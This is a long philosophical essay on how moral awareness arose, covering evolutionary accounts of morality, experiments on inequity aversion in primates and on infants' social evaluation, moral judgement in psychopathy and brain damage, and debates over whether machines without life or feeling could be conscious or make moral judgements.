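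Critics such as Bernard Williams reply that wanting others not to interfere is different from thinking that they are obliged not to. A chess player needs her queen and tries to protect it, but she does not think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Gewirth could point out that people can give up chess but cannot give up acting. That shows how badly an agent needs her freedom, but not that anyone else has a duty to respect it. The argument seems to fail at this step unless the agent already thinks in terms of what people owe one another.

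Even if Gewirth's argument succeeds, it does not show that every agent has moral awareness. When Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, he did not know that the rules of arithmetic committed him to the opposite conclusion. Similarly, a creature that acts for purposes could be committed to rights for everyone without ever having thought of a right. The argument might persuade a selfish philosopher to respect other people, but it could not explain how our ancestors came to think they should respect others.

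### Norms that grew out of cooperation

Philip Kitcher tries to explain this historically, in three stages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Our ancestors lived in mixed groups like those of chimpanzees, where weaker individuals did better if they formed alliances. They could not work out in detail whom it would benefit them to help, so natural selection favoured a "blind tendency" to respond to what a possible partner wanted. This altruism was weak, and selfish desires often overrode it. The groups had to stay small, and their members spent a lot of time making peace, for example by grooming one another.

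People could form much larger groups when they began to make and follow rules, which guilt and resentment reinforced. Those who reliably followed the rules gained a reputation as good partners and could join more shared projects. Over thousands of years, cultures developed these early rules into today's moral systems.

Kitcher explains why a capacity to follow rules would have been useful. But he allows in *The Ethical Project* (2011) that the first people to follow rules may have done so out of fear. His account then has the same difficulty as Darwin's, since someone who obeys out of fear of punishment need not think that disobedience would be wrong.

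Cooperation itself does not require moral judgement either. Suppose two selfish hunters each gain 3 units of food whenever they cooperate. One of them could cheat and gain 5, but the other would never trust him again, and he would get only 1 on every later hunt. If p is the chance that each hunt will be followed by another, he can expect a total of 3 ÷ (1 − p) from cooperating and 5 + p ÷ (1 − p) from cheating. He gains more by cooperating whenever p is above ½. Hunters who expected to meet again could therefore keep their agreements out of self-interest alone.

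Michael Tomasello, in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), gives a more detailed account of how people came to hold one another to standards. He thinks that by about 400,000 years ago, early humans had to find much of their food with partners. If one hunter chased an animal towards another who waited with a spear, both understood how each job should be done, whoever was doing it. A hunter who blamed his partner for leaving his post would have to accept blame for doing the same. Later, as groups grew, people applied such standards to every member of their culture.

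This comes closer to moral judgement than Darwin's regret does, because the standard does not depend on what either hunter feels. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Evolution of Morality*, another review of Joyce's book, notes that judging a case by a standard seems to involve the idea that the same standard covers similar cases. But some standards are only about skill. A hunter who throws his spear badly has failed at his job without wronging anyone, whereas one who sneaks off with the meat has wronged his partner.

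Tomasello attributes the difference to partners coming to see each other as equally deserving. Someone who got less than his share could protest and, if that did not help, find another partner. *Morality: An Evolutionary Account* likewise traces moral norms to groups whose members had both shared and conflicting interests. It adds that moral argument can produce impartial standards. A hunter who demanded half the meat would do better to appeal to a rule his partner could also accept than to say he wanted it.

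These accounts help explain why intelligent cooperators would develop moral judgement, but they do not show that it was inevitable. Some groups might have stayed together through affection, fear and self-interest alone. Direct evidence about the earliest stages is also scarce, since spears and bones can show that people hunted together but not whether a hunter felt guilty for deserting his partner.

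### Moral belief and moral truth

Someone could accept any of these histories and still wonder whether people's moral beliefs are true. Swinburne uses "moral awareness" to mean awareness of moral truths, so he needs to explain both why people have moral beliefs and how they came to have some true ones.

He thinks the basic moral truths are logically necessary and therefore need no explanation, so he does not use their existence to argue for God. Whether it is good to give a beggar £10 depends on whether the beggar will spend it on food or on drugs that will kill him. But if two acts are alike in all such ways, one cannot be right and the other wrong. On this view, the wrongness of cruelty, like the fact that two and two make four, needs no cause, but people's knowledge that cruelty is wrong does need one.

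Sometimes the truth of a belief helps to explain why someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who believes there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 because she has followed a proof that there is always one between a number and its double. The entry suggests that people might similarly believe in equal human dignity because they have grasped that human beings have it. If so, natural selection would not fully explain their belief, though it might explain their ability to reason.

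Joyce thinks simple arithmetic is useful because it is true. If three lions go into a thicket and two come out, someone who thinks none are left may be eaten. But Joyce thinks a belief that cheating is wrong could hold a group together even if nothing were really wrong. Bartle (2022) explains in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that Joyce compares morality to a useful fiction. The contrast with arithmetic does not show that morality is a fiction, since a belief that spread because it was useful might still be true. It only gives us a reason to doubt our moral beliefs.

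### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a related argument against realists, who think that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks of them, even after careful reflection. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, care for their children and return favours. Creatures that saw an act's danger as a reason to do it, or kinship as a reason to attack someone, would have left few descendants.

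Natural selection influenced moral judgement mostly indirectly. It favoured feelings, such as an urge to protect one's young, which people much later put into words and sometimes rejected. But if the feelings had been different, the judgements would probably have been different too. Street's examples resemble Darwin's bees. In one, if humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that circumstances often called for killing other men's children.

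Realists then have to say whether natural selection's influence on our values had anything to do with the moral truth. If it did not, most of our values are probably mistaken, because they could match the truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Careful thought would not help, in Street's view, because we can criticise some of our values only by relying on others, and natural selection has influenced them all.

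On another account, natural selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation because there is a simpler one. Just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot pan and a Venus flytrap closes on an insect, the judgement that one should return favours got people to return them, which benefited them. Biologists can explain the success of this judgement without supposing that it is true. Artiga (2015), however, argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth all fail.

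Street concludes that realism is false, but not that nothing is valuable. If what is good depends on what creatures value, it is no coincidence that our values are often right.

### Nagel's opposite conclusion

In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel agrees with Street that realism conflicts with a Darwinian explanation of our values. But he is more certain that pain is really bad, and not just something we hate and avoid, than he is of the Darwinian explanation, so he rejects the explanation. This is one of his reasons for thinking that nature tends to produce creatures that can recognise value.

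If Street and Nagel are right that the Darwinian explanation and realism conflict, the probabilities of the two cannot add up to more than 1. Someone who gives the Darwinian explanation a probability of 0.9 and realism a probability of 0.6 must therefore lower at least one of them. Nagel's certainty that pain is bad settles the matter only if it is certainty about realism. An opponent could be equally sure that pain is bad, but think it is bad because of the attitudes of those who feel it.

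A realist can also deny that there is a conflict. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) considers the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, and argues that Darwin's theory gives realists nothing new to worry about whether the claim is true or false. If it is true, natural selection has led us towards many true beliefs without having to detect value. It made us both enjoy and value such things as food and company, which really are mostly good because we enjoy them. If the claim is false, many of our deepest convictions are wrong, and the scepticism that Street calls far-fetched is correct.

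This also weakens Street's claim that true values would be an incredible coincidence. Suppose six of our values each had an independent 1 in 2 chance of being true. The chance that all six were true would be 1 in 64. But if the single claim about pleasure and pain settled all six, the chance would be 1 in 2. There is no agreed way to count the possibilities, which was also a problem for arguments about psychophysical harmony.

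Street could object that Skarsaune relies on a value judgement to defend value judgements, but people also have to rely on their senses to check whether their senses are reliable. A more serious limitation is that the defence covers only pleasure and pain, so it does not explain how anyone could know that it is wrong to break a promise to a dead friend. Bartle accepts a narrow morality of this kind. He argues that realism is safe from arguments like Street's if the right act is whichever one produces the most valuable experiences, counting everyone equally.

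Skarsaune's defence also assumes that useful things usually feel good. In the imagined world where pain and pleasure are swapped, people would praise a good dinner as warmly as we do, although eating it hurt. If pain is usually bad, as Skarsaune assumes, evolution would have led them to mistaken judgements about what is good. Realists who defend moral knowledge in this way therefore depend on the same fit between experience and behaviour that dualists find hard to explain.

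## Evidence of moral awareness in animals, infants and psychopathy

Darwin, Kitcher and Tomasello all start with animals that felt and acted but did not yet judge anything to be wrong. It is hard to tell whether any living creature is still like this. Monkeys and babies cannot say what they think of an act, so researchers study what they refuse, reach for or look at. Researchers can ask adults directly, but adults may give the answer that makes them look good.

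Suppose a father cuts a cake and gives his daughter a bigger slice than his son. The boy may want the bigger slice, which is a preference. He may be surprised because the slices are usually equal, which is an expectation. His sister may feel sorry for him, which is concern. But a child shows moral awareness only if he or she thinks their father ought to have cut the cake fairly.

### Monkeys, apes and unequal rewards

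In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested five female capuchin monkeys that had learned to trade a small rock for food. The monkeys sat in pairs, and each had 25 turns per session. When both got cucumber, they nearly always returned the rock. When the partner got a grape instead, the other monkey often kept the rock or refused the cucumber, sometimes throwing one or the other out of the cage. Refusals were most common when the partner got the grape without doing anything.

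The monkeys may have been objecting to unfair treatment, or they may have lost interest in cucumber once they had seen a grape. To check, Brosnan and de Waal put grapes in the neighbouring compartment when it was empty. The monkeys refused more often in this condition too. Brosnan and de Waal pointed out that these refusals became rarer during a session, whereas refusals became more common when a partner was getting the grapes. But the evidence for this difference is weak, because with five animals their test could not give a p-value below 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.06, even if all five changed in the same direction.

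In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) combined the original records of 23 studies of inequity aversion, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They compared two explanations for the animals' refusals. If animals dislike getting less than a partner, they should refuse more often when a partner gets the better food. If they are only disappointed, they should refuse more often whenever they see better food they won't get.

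The results favoured disappointment as the explanation for refusals. Seeing better food multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.67, so an animal that would otherwise refuse 10 per cent of offers would refuse about 16 per cent. In trials where the animals saw better food, it made no difference whether a partner received it (estimated odds ratio 1.00, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 1.41).

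This is good evidence against a strong dislike of inequality across all these species, but weaker evidence about capuchins in particular. Only three of the studies, covering 30 capuchins, allowed the last comparison, and their results are compatible with either no effect or a doubling of the odds. Ritov and colleagues also had to leave out experiments on dogs, which often report a dislike of inequality, because those experiments usually count how many times a dog obeys a command.

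An animal might also refuse food because it is disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it a grape and did not. Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this by having either a person or a machine give food to nine chimpanzees. The chimpanzees refused the food more often when a person gave it, whether or not they had a partner. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* reports that 12 macaques also refused food from a person more often than from a machine.

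Bonobos may be different. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) combines new and earlier data on nine bonobos. The odds that a bonobo would exchange a token for food were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got something better. Both foods were always in view, so seeing the better one does not explain the difference. In a second experiment with six bonobos, refusals were most common when a machine gave a partner better food, but only three of the six took part in that condition, so the finding needs repeating with more animals. The bonobos did not refuse more often when a person gave the partner better food, and Radovanović and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

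Even if bonobos do mind getting less than their partners, they could want what their partners have without thinking the division wrong. An objection from the animal that got more would be stronger evidence of moral awareness. According to *Inequity aversion in dogs*, researchers do not usually see this in animals, though one study reported it in chimpanzees.

Another way to look for moral judgement is to see how animals react when they have nothing to gain or lose. In 2012 Katrin Riedl and colleagues let chimpanzees punish a thief by making the stolen food collapse out of reach. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the thief had taken their own food, but not when it had taken another chimpanzee's. Their punishments look more like retaliation than enforcement of a rule, though they may have thought it wrong to steal from others and not cared enough to act.

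Some animals seem to notice how others behave towards third parties. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025) reports an experiment in which both species watched videos of social interactions that ranged from aggressive to cooperative. Both preferred individuals who behaved more cooperatively. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* (2025) reports no such preference in another species, and the results for dogs are mixed. But a chimpanzee has practical reasons to prefer a cooperative companion, so its preference need not involve thinking that uncooperative behaviour is wrong.

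### Infants who watch helpers and hinderers

The macaque experiment borrowed its method from research on babies. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-old babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it back down. When the babies were then given a choice between the two characters, 14 of the 16 older babies and all 12 younger ones reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer.

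Unlike the capuchins, the babies were reacting to events that did not affect them. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, quoted by the science journalist Goldman, call this one crucial component of genuine moral judgement. The babies' lack of a personal stake rules out simple envy, but a baby might still reach for the helper because helpful people are good to be near.

Damian Scarf and colleagues propose a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* They noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill after the helper had pushed it up, and argue that babies may just like whichever character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replies in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that babies' preference for the helper depends on whether the climber looks towards the top of the hill, a cue to what it is trying to do.

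Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed detailed advice from Hamlin and used animated videos, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and analysed data from 567. When the climber was a character with a goal, 49.3 per cent of infants chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.9 per cent chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from the 50 per cent expected by chance. If most babies preferred helpers as strongly as those in the original study did,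 an experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected it.

Babies may still prefer helpers in other situations. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used a story that seems to work better than the hill story. A toy bear drops its ball, and one rabbit rolls it back while another runs off with it. Twenty-four infants watched at home over a video call, and 22 of them then looked longer at the helpful rabbit. If infants were equally likely to favour either rabbit, at least 22 of 24 would favour the helper in only about one in 56,000 experiments.

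The preference was fragile. In the next experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other was consistent. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more often, and the infants did not seem to notice when the inconsistent rabbit changed its behaviour. When the exception came first, Woo and colleagues found no sign of a preference.

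An infant may also look longer at a rabbit without approving of it. The infant might find the helper more interesting, or might be learning who likes whom. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) points out that when a baby sees one character help another, the baby may conclude that the helper cares about that individual, not that the helper is nice in general.

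The same paper notes that infants usually expect people to divide things equally. This is an expectation about what people will do, which is different from a view about what they should do. For example, someone can be surprised that a train arrives on time without thinking it should have been late.

According to *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* (2026), toddlers comfort people in distress, which suggests concern. By the age of three, children protest when someone mistreats another person, and they intervene as much for another victim as for themselves. A child who protests on someone else's behalf may be making a moral judgement, though she may just feel sorry for the victim.

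A six-month-old baby is therefore one of the best candidates for a conscious agent without moral awareness. She can feel hunger and reach for a toy, and the results of these experiments can be explained without assuming that she thinks the hinderer did wrong. The experiments do not rule out that thought, since she might have it and be unable to show it.

### Whether an act would still be wrong if the rules allowed it

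In the best-known test for children who can talk, researchers describe a child who breaks a rule, for example by talking in class or pulling someone's hair, and ask whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three usually say talking would then be fine, but hitting or pulling hair would still be wrong. Psychologists call acts like talking in class conventional transgressions and acts like hitting moral transgressions.

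This test comes closer to moral judgement than the puppet experiments do. If a girl thought hitting was bad only because teachers punish it, she should say it becomes fine when the teacher allows it. When she says it would still be wrong, she seems to recognise a standard that does not depend on what anyone in charge wants. But she may just be repeating what her parents have told her about hitting.

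Psychologists have used the test to find out whether people with psychopathy lack moral awareness. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that typically involves a lack of empathy and callous, impulsive and manipulative behaviour. In 1995 James Blair gave the test to twenty patients in British secure hospitals, ten with psychopathy and ten without. The psychopathic patients had trouble telling the two kinds of transgression apart, as *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes.

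They tended to say, mistakenly, that even conventional transgressions would be wrong whatever the rules. They did not say that hurting someone would be fine if the rules allowed it, as we might expect from people with no moral sense. One explanation is that, because they had little empathy, they could not see what makes hurting someone different from breaking a rule about talking. But Blair also suspected that they wanted to convince the hospital that they had reformed, since patients hoping for release have good reason to condemn everything on the list.

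Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version in 2012 that made this strategy useless. They told participants that half of the listed acts were morally wrong and asked them to pick out which ones. Among 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well they did, but intelligence and some psychopathic traits did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

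This result is more convincing than Blair's because the sample is larger and the design is better. But the forced choice may measure only whether someone knows which acts other people consider immoral. A prisoner could sort the acts correctly without judging any of them to be wrong, just as the new waiter knows the kitchen's rule about spoiled fish but rejects it.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study designed to separate these two kinds of knowledge. Researchers asked some American adults whether they personally found certain acts acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ from others in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

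In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered dilemmas in which they could harm one person to help several. Students with stronger psychopathic traits more often said they would cause the harm, but were no more likely to say it was acceptable. If this is also true of people with severe psychopathy, they may know that an act is wrong but not care.

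However, students with high questionnaire scores are very different from violent offenders. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports a study of criminal offenders in which the total psychopathy score was again not clearly related to moral decisions, although individual parts of the score were. Standard dilemmas may also miss the relevant difficulty because, according to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, they mainly test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything for a victim. People with psychopathy may do worse when judging acts that frighten or upset others.

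Psychopathy suggests that someone can have little concern for others and still classify acts as right or wrong much as other people do. It is therefore not a clear example of conscious agents without moral awareness.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Some people become selfish and insensitive after damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, although their intelligence and memory are normal. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* lists egocentricity, poor decisions and a lack of empathy among the main effects of such damage in adulthood.

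These patients still make moral judgements, but sometimes unusual ones. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that they are more likely than other people to approve of harming someone to benefit a greater number. Healthy people tend to sweat slightly more when they are reluctant to approve of such harm, but these patients show no such response before they approve of it. This suggests that emotion influences what people judge to be right. The patients' approval can still be a moral judgement, since many philosophers also think it can be right to harm one person to save several.

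Damage in early childhood seems to have a more serious effect. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described a woman of 20 and a man of 23 who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* says that both lacked empathy and behaved amorally. When Anderson's team asked them about moral dilemmas, the two answered mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as children often do. Patients who suffered similar damage as adults could still explain the relevant moral rules.

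These two patients are therefore closer than Blair's to being adult agents without moral awareness. But their interview scores were based on the reasons they gave, and people can think something wrong without being able to say why. Both patients were also impulsive, and a brain injury can change much else about how a child learns and how others treat her.

Later cases support the idea that the age at which damage occurs matters. *The neurobiology of moral sense* links damage before age 16 with severe antisocial behaviour. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared people who suffered damage in childhood with people who suffered it in adulthood. Those with early damage were more willing than healthy people to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting others for their own benefit, while those with later damage rejected such acts as often as healthy people.

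This is what we would expect if the region helps children to learn moral judgement but adults can keep much of what they have learned without it. But such cases are rare, and *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* adds that some effects of early damage may not appear until later. Approving of one's own selfish acts also does not show a complete lack of moral awareness. A man who sees nothing wrong with cheating on his taxes may still think it wrong when an accountant steals from his neighbour.

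## Whether each achievement requires the ones before it

Everyone in the studies of infants, prisoners and people with brain injuries was alive and could feel and act. The studies therefore cannot show whether something that was not alive, or felt nothing, could judge an act to be wrong.

Life, consciousness, mental causation and moral awareness may well have appeared on Earth in that order, but the later ones might be able to exist without the earlier ones, even though calling them successive suggests otherwise. Builders of a stone arch need a wooden frame to hold up the stones, but the arch stands after they remove the frame. Similarly, living people might have to exist before a conscious machine could, even if the machine itself was not alive.

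### Consciousness without life

Many theists believe in a God who is conscious but does not eat, grow or reproduce. Sinhababu imagines a universe of lovesick electrons, which contains minds but no organisms. Both ideas may be false, perhaps even impossible, but neither contradicts itself the way "married bachelor" does. Philosophers and neuroscientists mostly argue about whether anything in our universe could be conscious without being alive.

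In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth (2025) defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. Because the first view gives a necessary condition for consciousness and the second a sufficient one, both would be true if only living cells could carry out the right computations. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) similarly treats biological naturalism as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter.

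Seth argues that brains, unlike computers, have no clear division between hardware and software. For example, some neurons seem to fire partly to stop damaging chemicals from building up inside them, so the same activity both sends signals and keeps the cell alive. He adds that simulating a process does not always reproduce it, since nobody gets wet when a computer simulates a storm. But Seth accepts that a computer simulating a chess player does play a kind of chess. A functionalist thinks pain is more like chess than like a storm, and the storm example gives no reason to reject that view.

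The brain constantly predicts the state of the body and corrects such things as blood pressure. In his positive argument, Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this work. That might explain why so much human experience is about hunger, pain and tiredness. It is less clear why something with no body to regulate could not experience seeing blue. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general view but thinks his reliance on prediction is probably a mistake.

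Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, suggest that the important feature of an organism may be that it maintains itself as a distinct unit and carries information from its past into its future. A machine might do this too. Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, so he could call such a machine alive. But if every conscious machine would count as alive for this reason, his claim would be true only because of how he used the word "alive".

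### Replacing neurons with chips

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that what a brain is made of does not matter to consciousness, as long as its parts affect one another in the same way. Suppose surgeons replace a cook's neurons one by one, until none are left, with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. At every stage she behaves just as before, and she still says it hurts when she burns her hand.

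Suppose the cook with the silicon brain feels nothing. Her experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way:

- If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known basic law of nature has a jump of this kind.
- If it faded gradually, there was a stage at which she said that her hand was throbbing but felt only a twinge. She would have been thinking clearly, yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible too, because rational people who are paying attention can usually tell what they feel.

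He concludes that her experience would very probably stay the same, and that the actual psychophysical laws therefore link experience to how a system is organised, whatever its material.

Ned Block objects that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Someone who thinks neurons matter will expect the cook's experience to change as silicon replaces them, and will not be surprised if she fails to notice. Chalmers can answer that we know of no rational person who fails so completely to notice changes in their own experience. But all the rational people we know of have brains made of neurons, so their accuracy is weak evidence about someone whose brain is half silicon.

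In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) describes another possibility, that partway through the operations there might be no definite answer to whether the cook still had her original pain. Similarly, a man who loses his hair one strand at a time is at some stage neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. It would never be true that the cook felt only a twinge, so she would never be wrong about a faint experience, and no single neuron would make the difference between pain and nothing.

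This reply works only if conscious experience is a pattern of activity across large parts of the brain, and Mogensen considers this assumption the reply's weakest point. Borderline cases of consciousness must also be possible, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. We can say exactly how many hairs the balding man has, but it is hard to say what a borderline pain would be like for the cook.

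Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. For instance, neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in a huge number of places. Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems organised like a brain, so it would still be true if no silicon system could be organised that way. He is right, but the principle therefore does not show that anything lifeless could be conscious. Experience might depend only on organisation, and only living cells might be capable of the right organisation.

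The cook would also still have a heart, a stomach and skin. To produce a conscious being that was not alive at all, the surgeons would have to replace those as well.

*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved elsewhere from different materials, and that it would be strange if only creatures made like us were conscious. That is a good reason to doubt that consciousness requires our chemistry. But the aliens would be alive, so the argument does not count against the view that consciousness requires life.

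His other objection is more relevant. Suppose a machine could learn, plan and cooperate as well as a person, but had no conscious experience because it lacked some chemical process that occurs in living cells. Consciousness would then seem to play no important part in these abilities. A biological naturalist could accept this, but it would bring her close to epiphenomenalism.

Most of the experts who gave forecasts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought conscious computers were possible in principle. Estimates for existing systems depend heavily on assumptions. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) calculated, under different assumptions, probabilities from below 0.01 to about 0.8 that current language models could be conscious. They warn that these figures only illustrate the effect of the assumptions.

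### Mental causes without consciousness

A cook thinking about her son's exam reaches to her left for the salt because she believes it is there, but she need not experience that belief. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the similar example of a traveller who takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country. Desires can work the same way. Someone may want a pen to write on a whiteboard, and pick one up, without any feeling of wanting it.

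Psychologists have also looked for goals that people do not know they have. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues gave people word puzzles, and those whose first puzzle contained words such as "win" and "achieve" did better on the next ones. They concluded that the words had given people an unconscious goal of doing well. But in 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues reported that they had twice tried to repeat this kind of experiment and found no effect. Ordinary beliefs, such as the one about the salt, are better evidence that unconscious states influence what people do.

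Philosophers disagree about whether such states are mental in their own right. John Searle argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. The cook's belief about the salt passes this test because she can bring it to mind, but the process that adjusts her pupils does not. On Searle's view, a creature that could never be conscious would have no mental states at all. Functionalists need not accept this restriction, since a robot that felt nothing could have states that, like beliefs, responded to evidence and combined with desires to produce action.

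The salt example is compatible with both views. It shows that a conscious person's belief can have effects when she is not conscious of it, but it does not show that something without any experience could have beliefs. If functionalists are right about beliefs, though, mental causation may have begun in animals that did not yet feel anything.

Kim thinks beliefs and desires have physical effects, and he contrasts them with the particular way a pain feels. This contrast also makes it doubtful that consciousness comes before mental causation, because if he is right, the mental states that most clearly affect behaviour do not have to feel like anything.

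### Moral judgement without feeling

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that only sentient beings could be moral agents. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires valuing some things over others, and Véliz thinks that only beings with feelings can value anything. On this view, a machine could store a list of "values" ranked by number, but none of them would matter to it.

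Véliz imagines a "moral zombie", which behaves like a moral person but feels nothing. A woman asks it to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain and so does not understand what is wrong.

Part of this argument is about motivation, where Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. Even if that is true, a creature without feelings might still have the moral awareness to judge that it ought to help someone, without being moved to do so. Véliz's claim about understanding is a more serious challenge, because a creature that did not understand what pain is could hardly judge that causing it is wrong.

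Semler replies that a robot without experience could understand a great deal about pain. It could know what causes pain, how pain changes people's behaviour and that people want it to stop. A blind person can similarly know a lot about red without knowing what red looks like. If someone asked why it was wrong to burn a child, the robot could explain in its own words and apply the explanation to a new case, such as leaving a child in a hot car. Semler also expects that it could tell moral rules from conventional ones and change its decisions when the relevant facts change.

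People often make moral judgements about experiences they have not had. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but many people think it is wrong to make one suffer. Véliz can answer that these people have all felt some pain or pleasure, and that this is enough to give them the idea of suffering. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without any experience, so the claim that a being could have it is partly speculative.

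People born unable to feel physical pain can presumably still tell that it is wrong to burn someone. Their case shows only that a person can condemn one kind of suffering without having felt it, because they can still be frightened or sad. Véliz's appeal to psychopathy doesn't test whether moral awareness requires sentience either, because people with psychopathy are also sentient.

Semler asks what the experience of pain would add to everything the robot already knows. One answer is that people who have been in pain know at first hand why it is bad, whereas the robot would have to take their word for it. But people often make judgements on someone else's word. A student can believe a theorem is true because her teacher says so, even if she cannot follow the proof. Likewise, the robot might judge that hurting people is wrong even if it did not fully grasp why.

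A non-sentient being could not have learned to make judgements about suffering in a universe where nothing had ever felt anything. Such judgements may therefore depend on sentient creatures existing somewhere, even if the one who judges is not sentient. It is less clear that rules about keeping promises or sharing fairly depend on sentience in this way.

Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm, only program it. That was a fair description of her examples, such as programs that find customers for poor-quality colleges. Today's chatbots change their answers when people give them reasons, so her argument now depends more on the claim that understanding requires feeling. She also worries that if we treat harmful systems as moral agents, the people who build them will escape blame. This is a good reason to keep holding those people responsible, but not evidence about what moral judgement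 requires.

### A spectator whose judgements move nothing

Suppose a woman sees a boy press a hot spoon against his sister's wrist. She correctly judges that he is doing wrong, but her judgement has no physical effects.

Paralysis alone would not put her in this position. Some people with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious and can make moral judgements, though they can move only their eyes. Their judgements may still change their brains, for example by leaving memories, which is mental causation. The same may be true of the "Weather Watchers" that Galen Strawson imagined in *Mental Reality* (1994). These creatures are rooted to the ground and think about the weather but have no tendency to behave in any way.

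Chalmers discusses a stranger case from Searle. As surgeons replace a man's neurons with chips, he finds that he is going blind and wants to say so, but he hears himself calmly report seeing a red object. In a moral version, the woman would be horrified to hear herself encouraging the boy. Chalmers replies that this horror would have nothing in her brain to depend on, since the remaining neurons and the chips would be doing just what her neurons had always done.

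Chalmers's reply is convincing unless thoughts can be independent of the brain. But it does not rule out a spectator whose judgements always agree with her behaviour. She judges that the boy is doing wrong, tells him to stop and takes the spoon, but her judgement causes neither action. If epiphenomenalism were true of judgements as well as feelings, everyone would be like her.

Such a person would probably not be judging. She has to move from one thought to another to conclude that the boy is doing wrong because he is hurting his sister. If her thoughts have no effects, they merely follow one another, like the shadows of Kim's moving car. An epiphenomenalist can say that her brain produces the thoughts in a sensible order. But then her brain does the reasoning, and her thought that the girl is in pain contributes nothing to the conclusion.

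Perhaps her thoughts could affect one another without affecting anything physical. Kim's argument about the headache and the wish for relief would rule this out for anyone whose thoughts depend on a brain. A soul that did not depend on a brain might watch the world and reason about it without affecting it. Functionalists define judgements partly by what they cause, so they would accept that a paralysed person could make judgements, but not that a judgement could have no effects.

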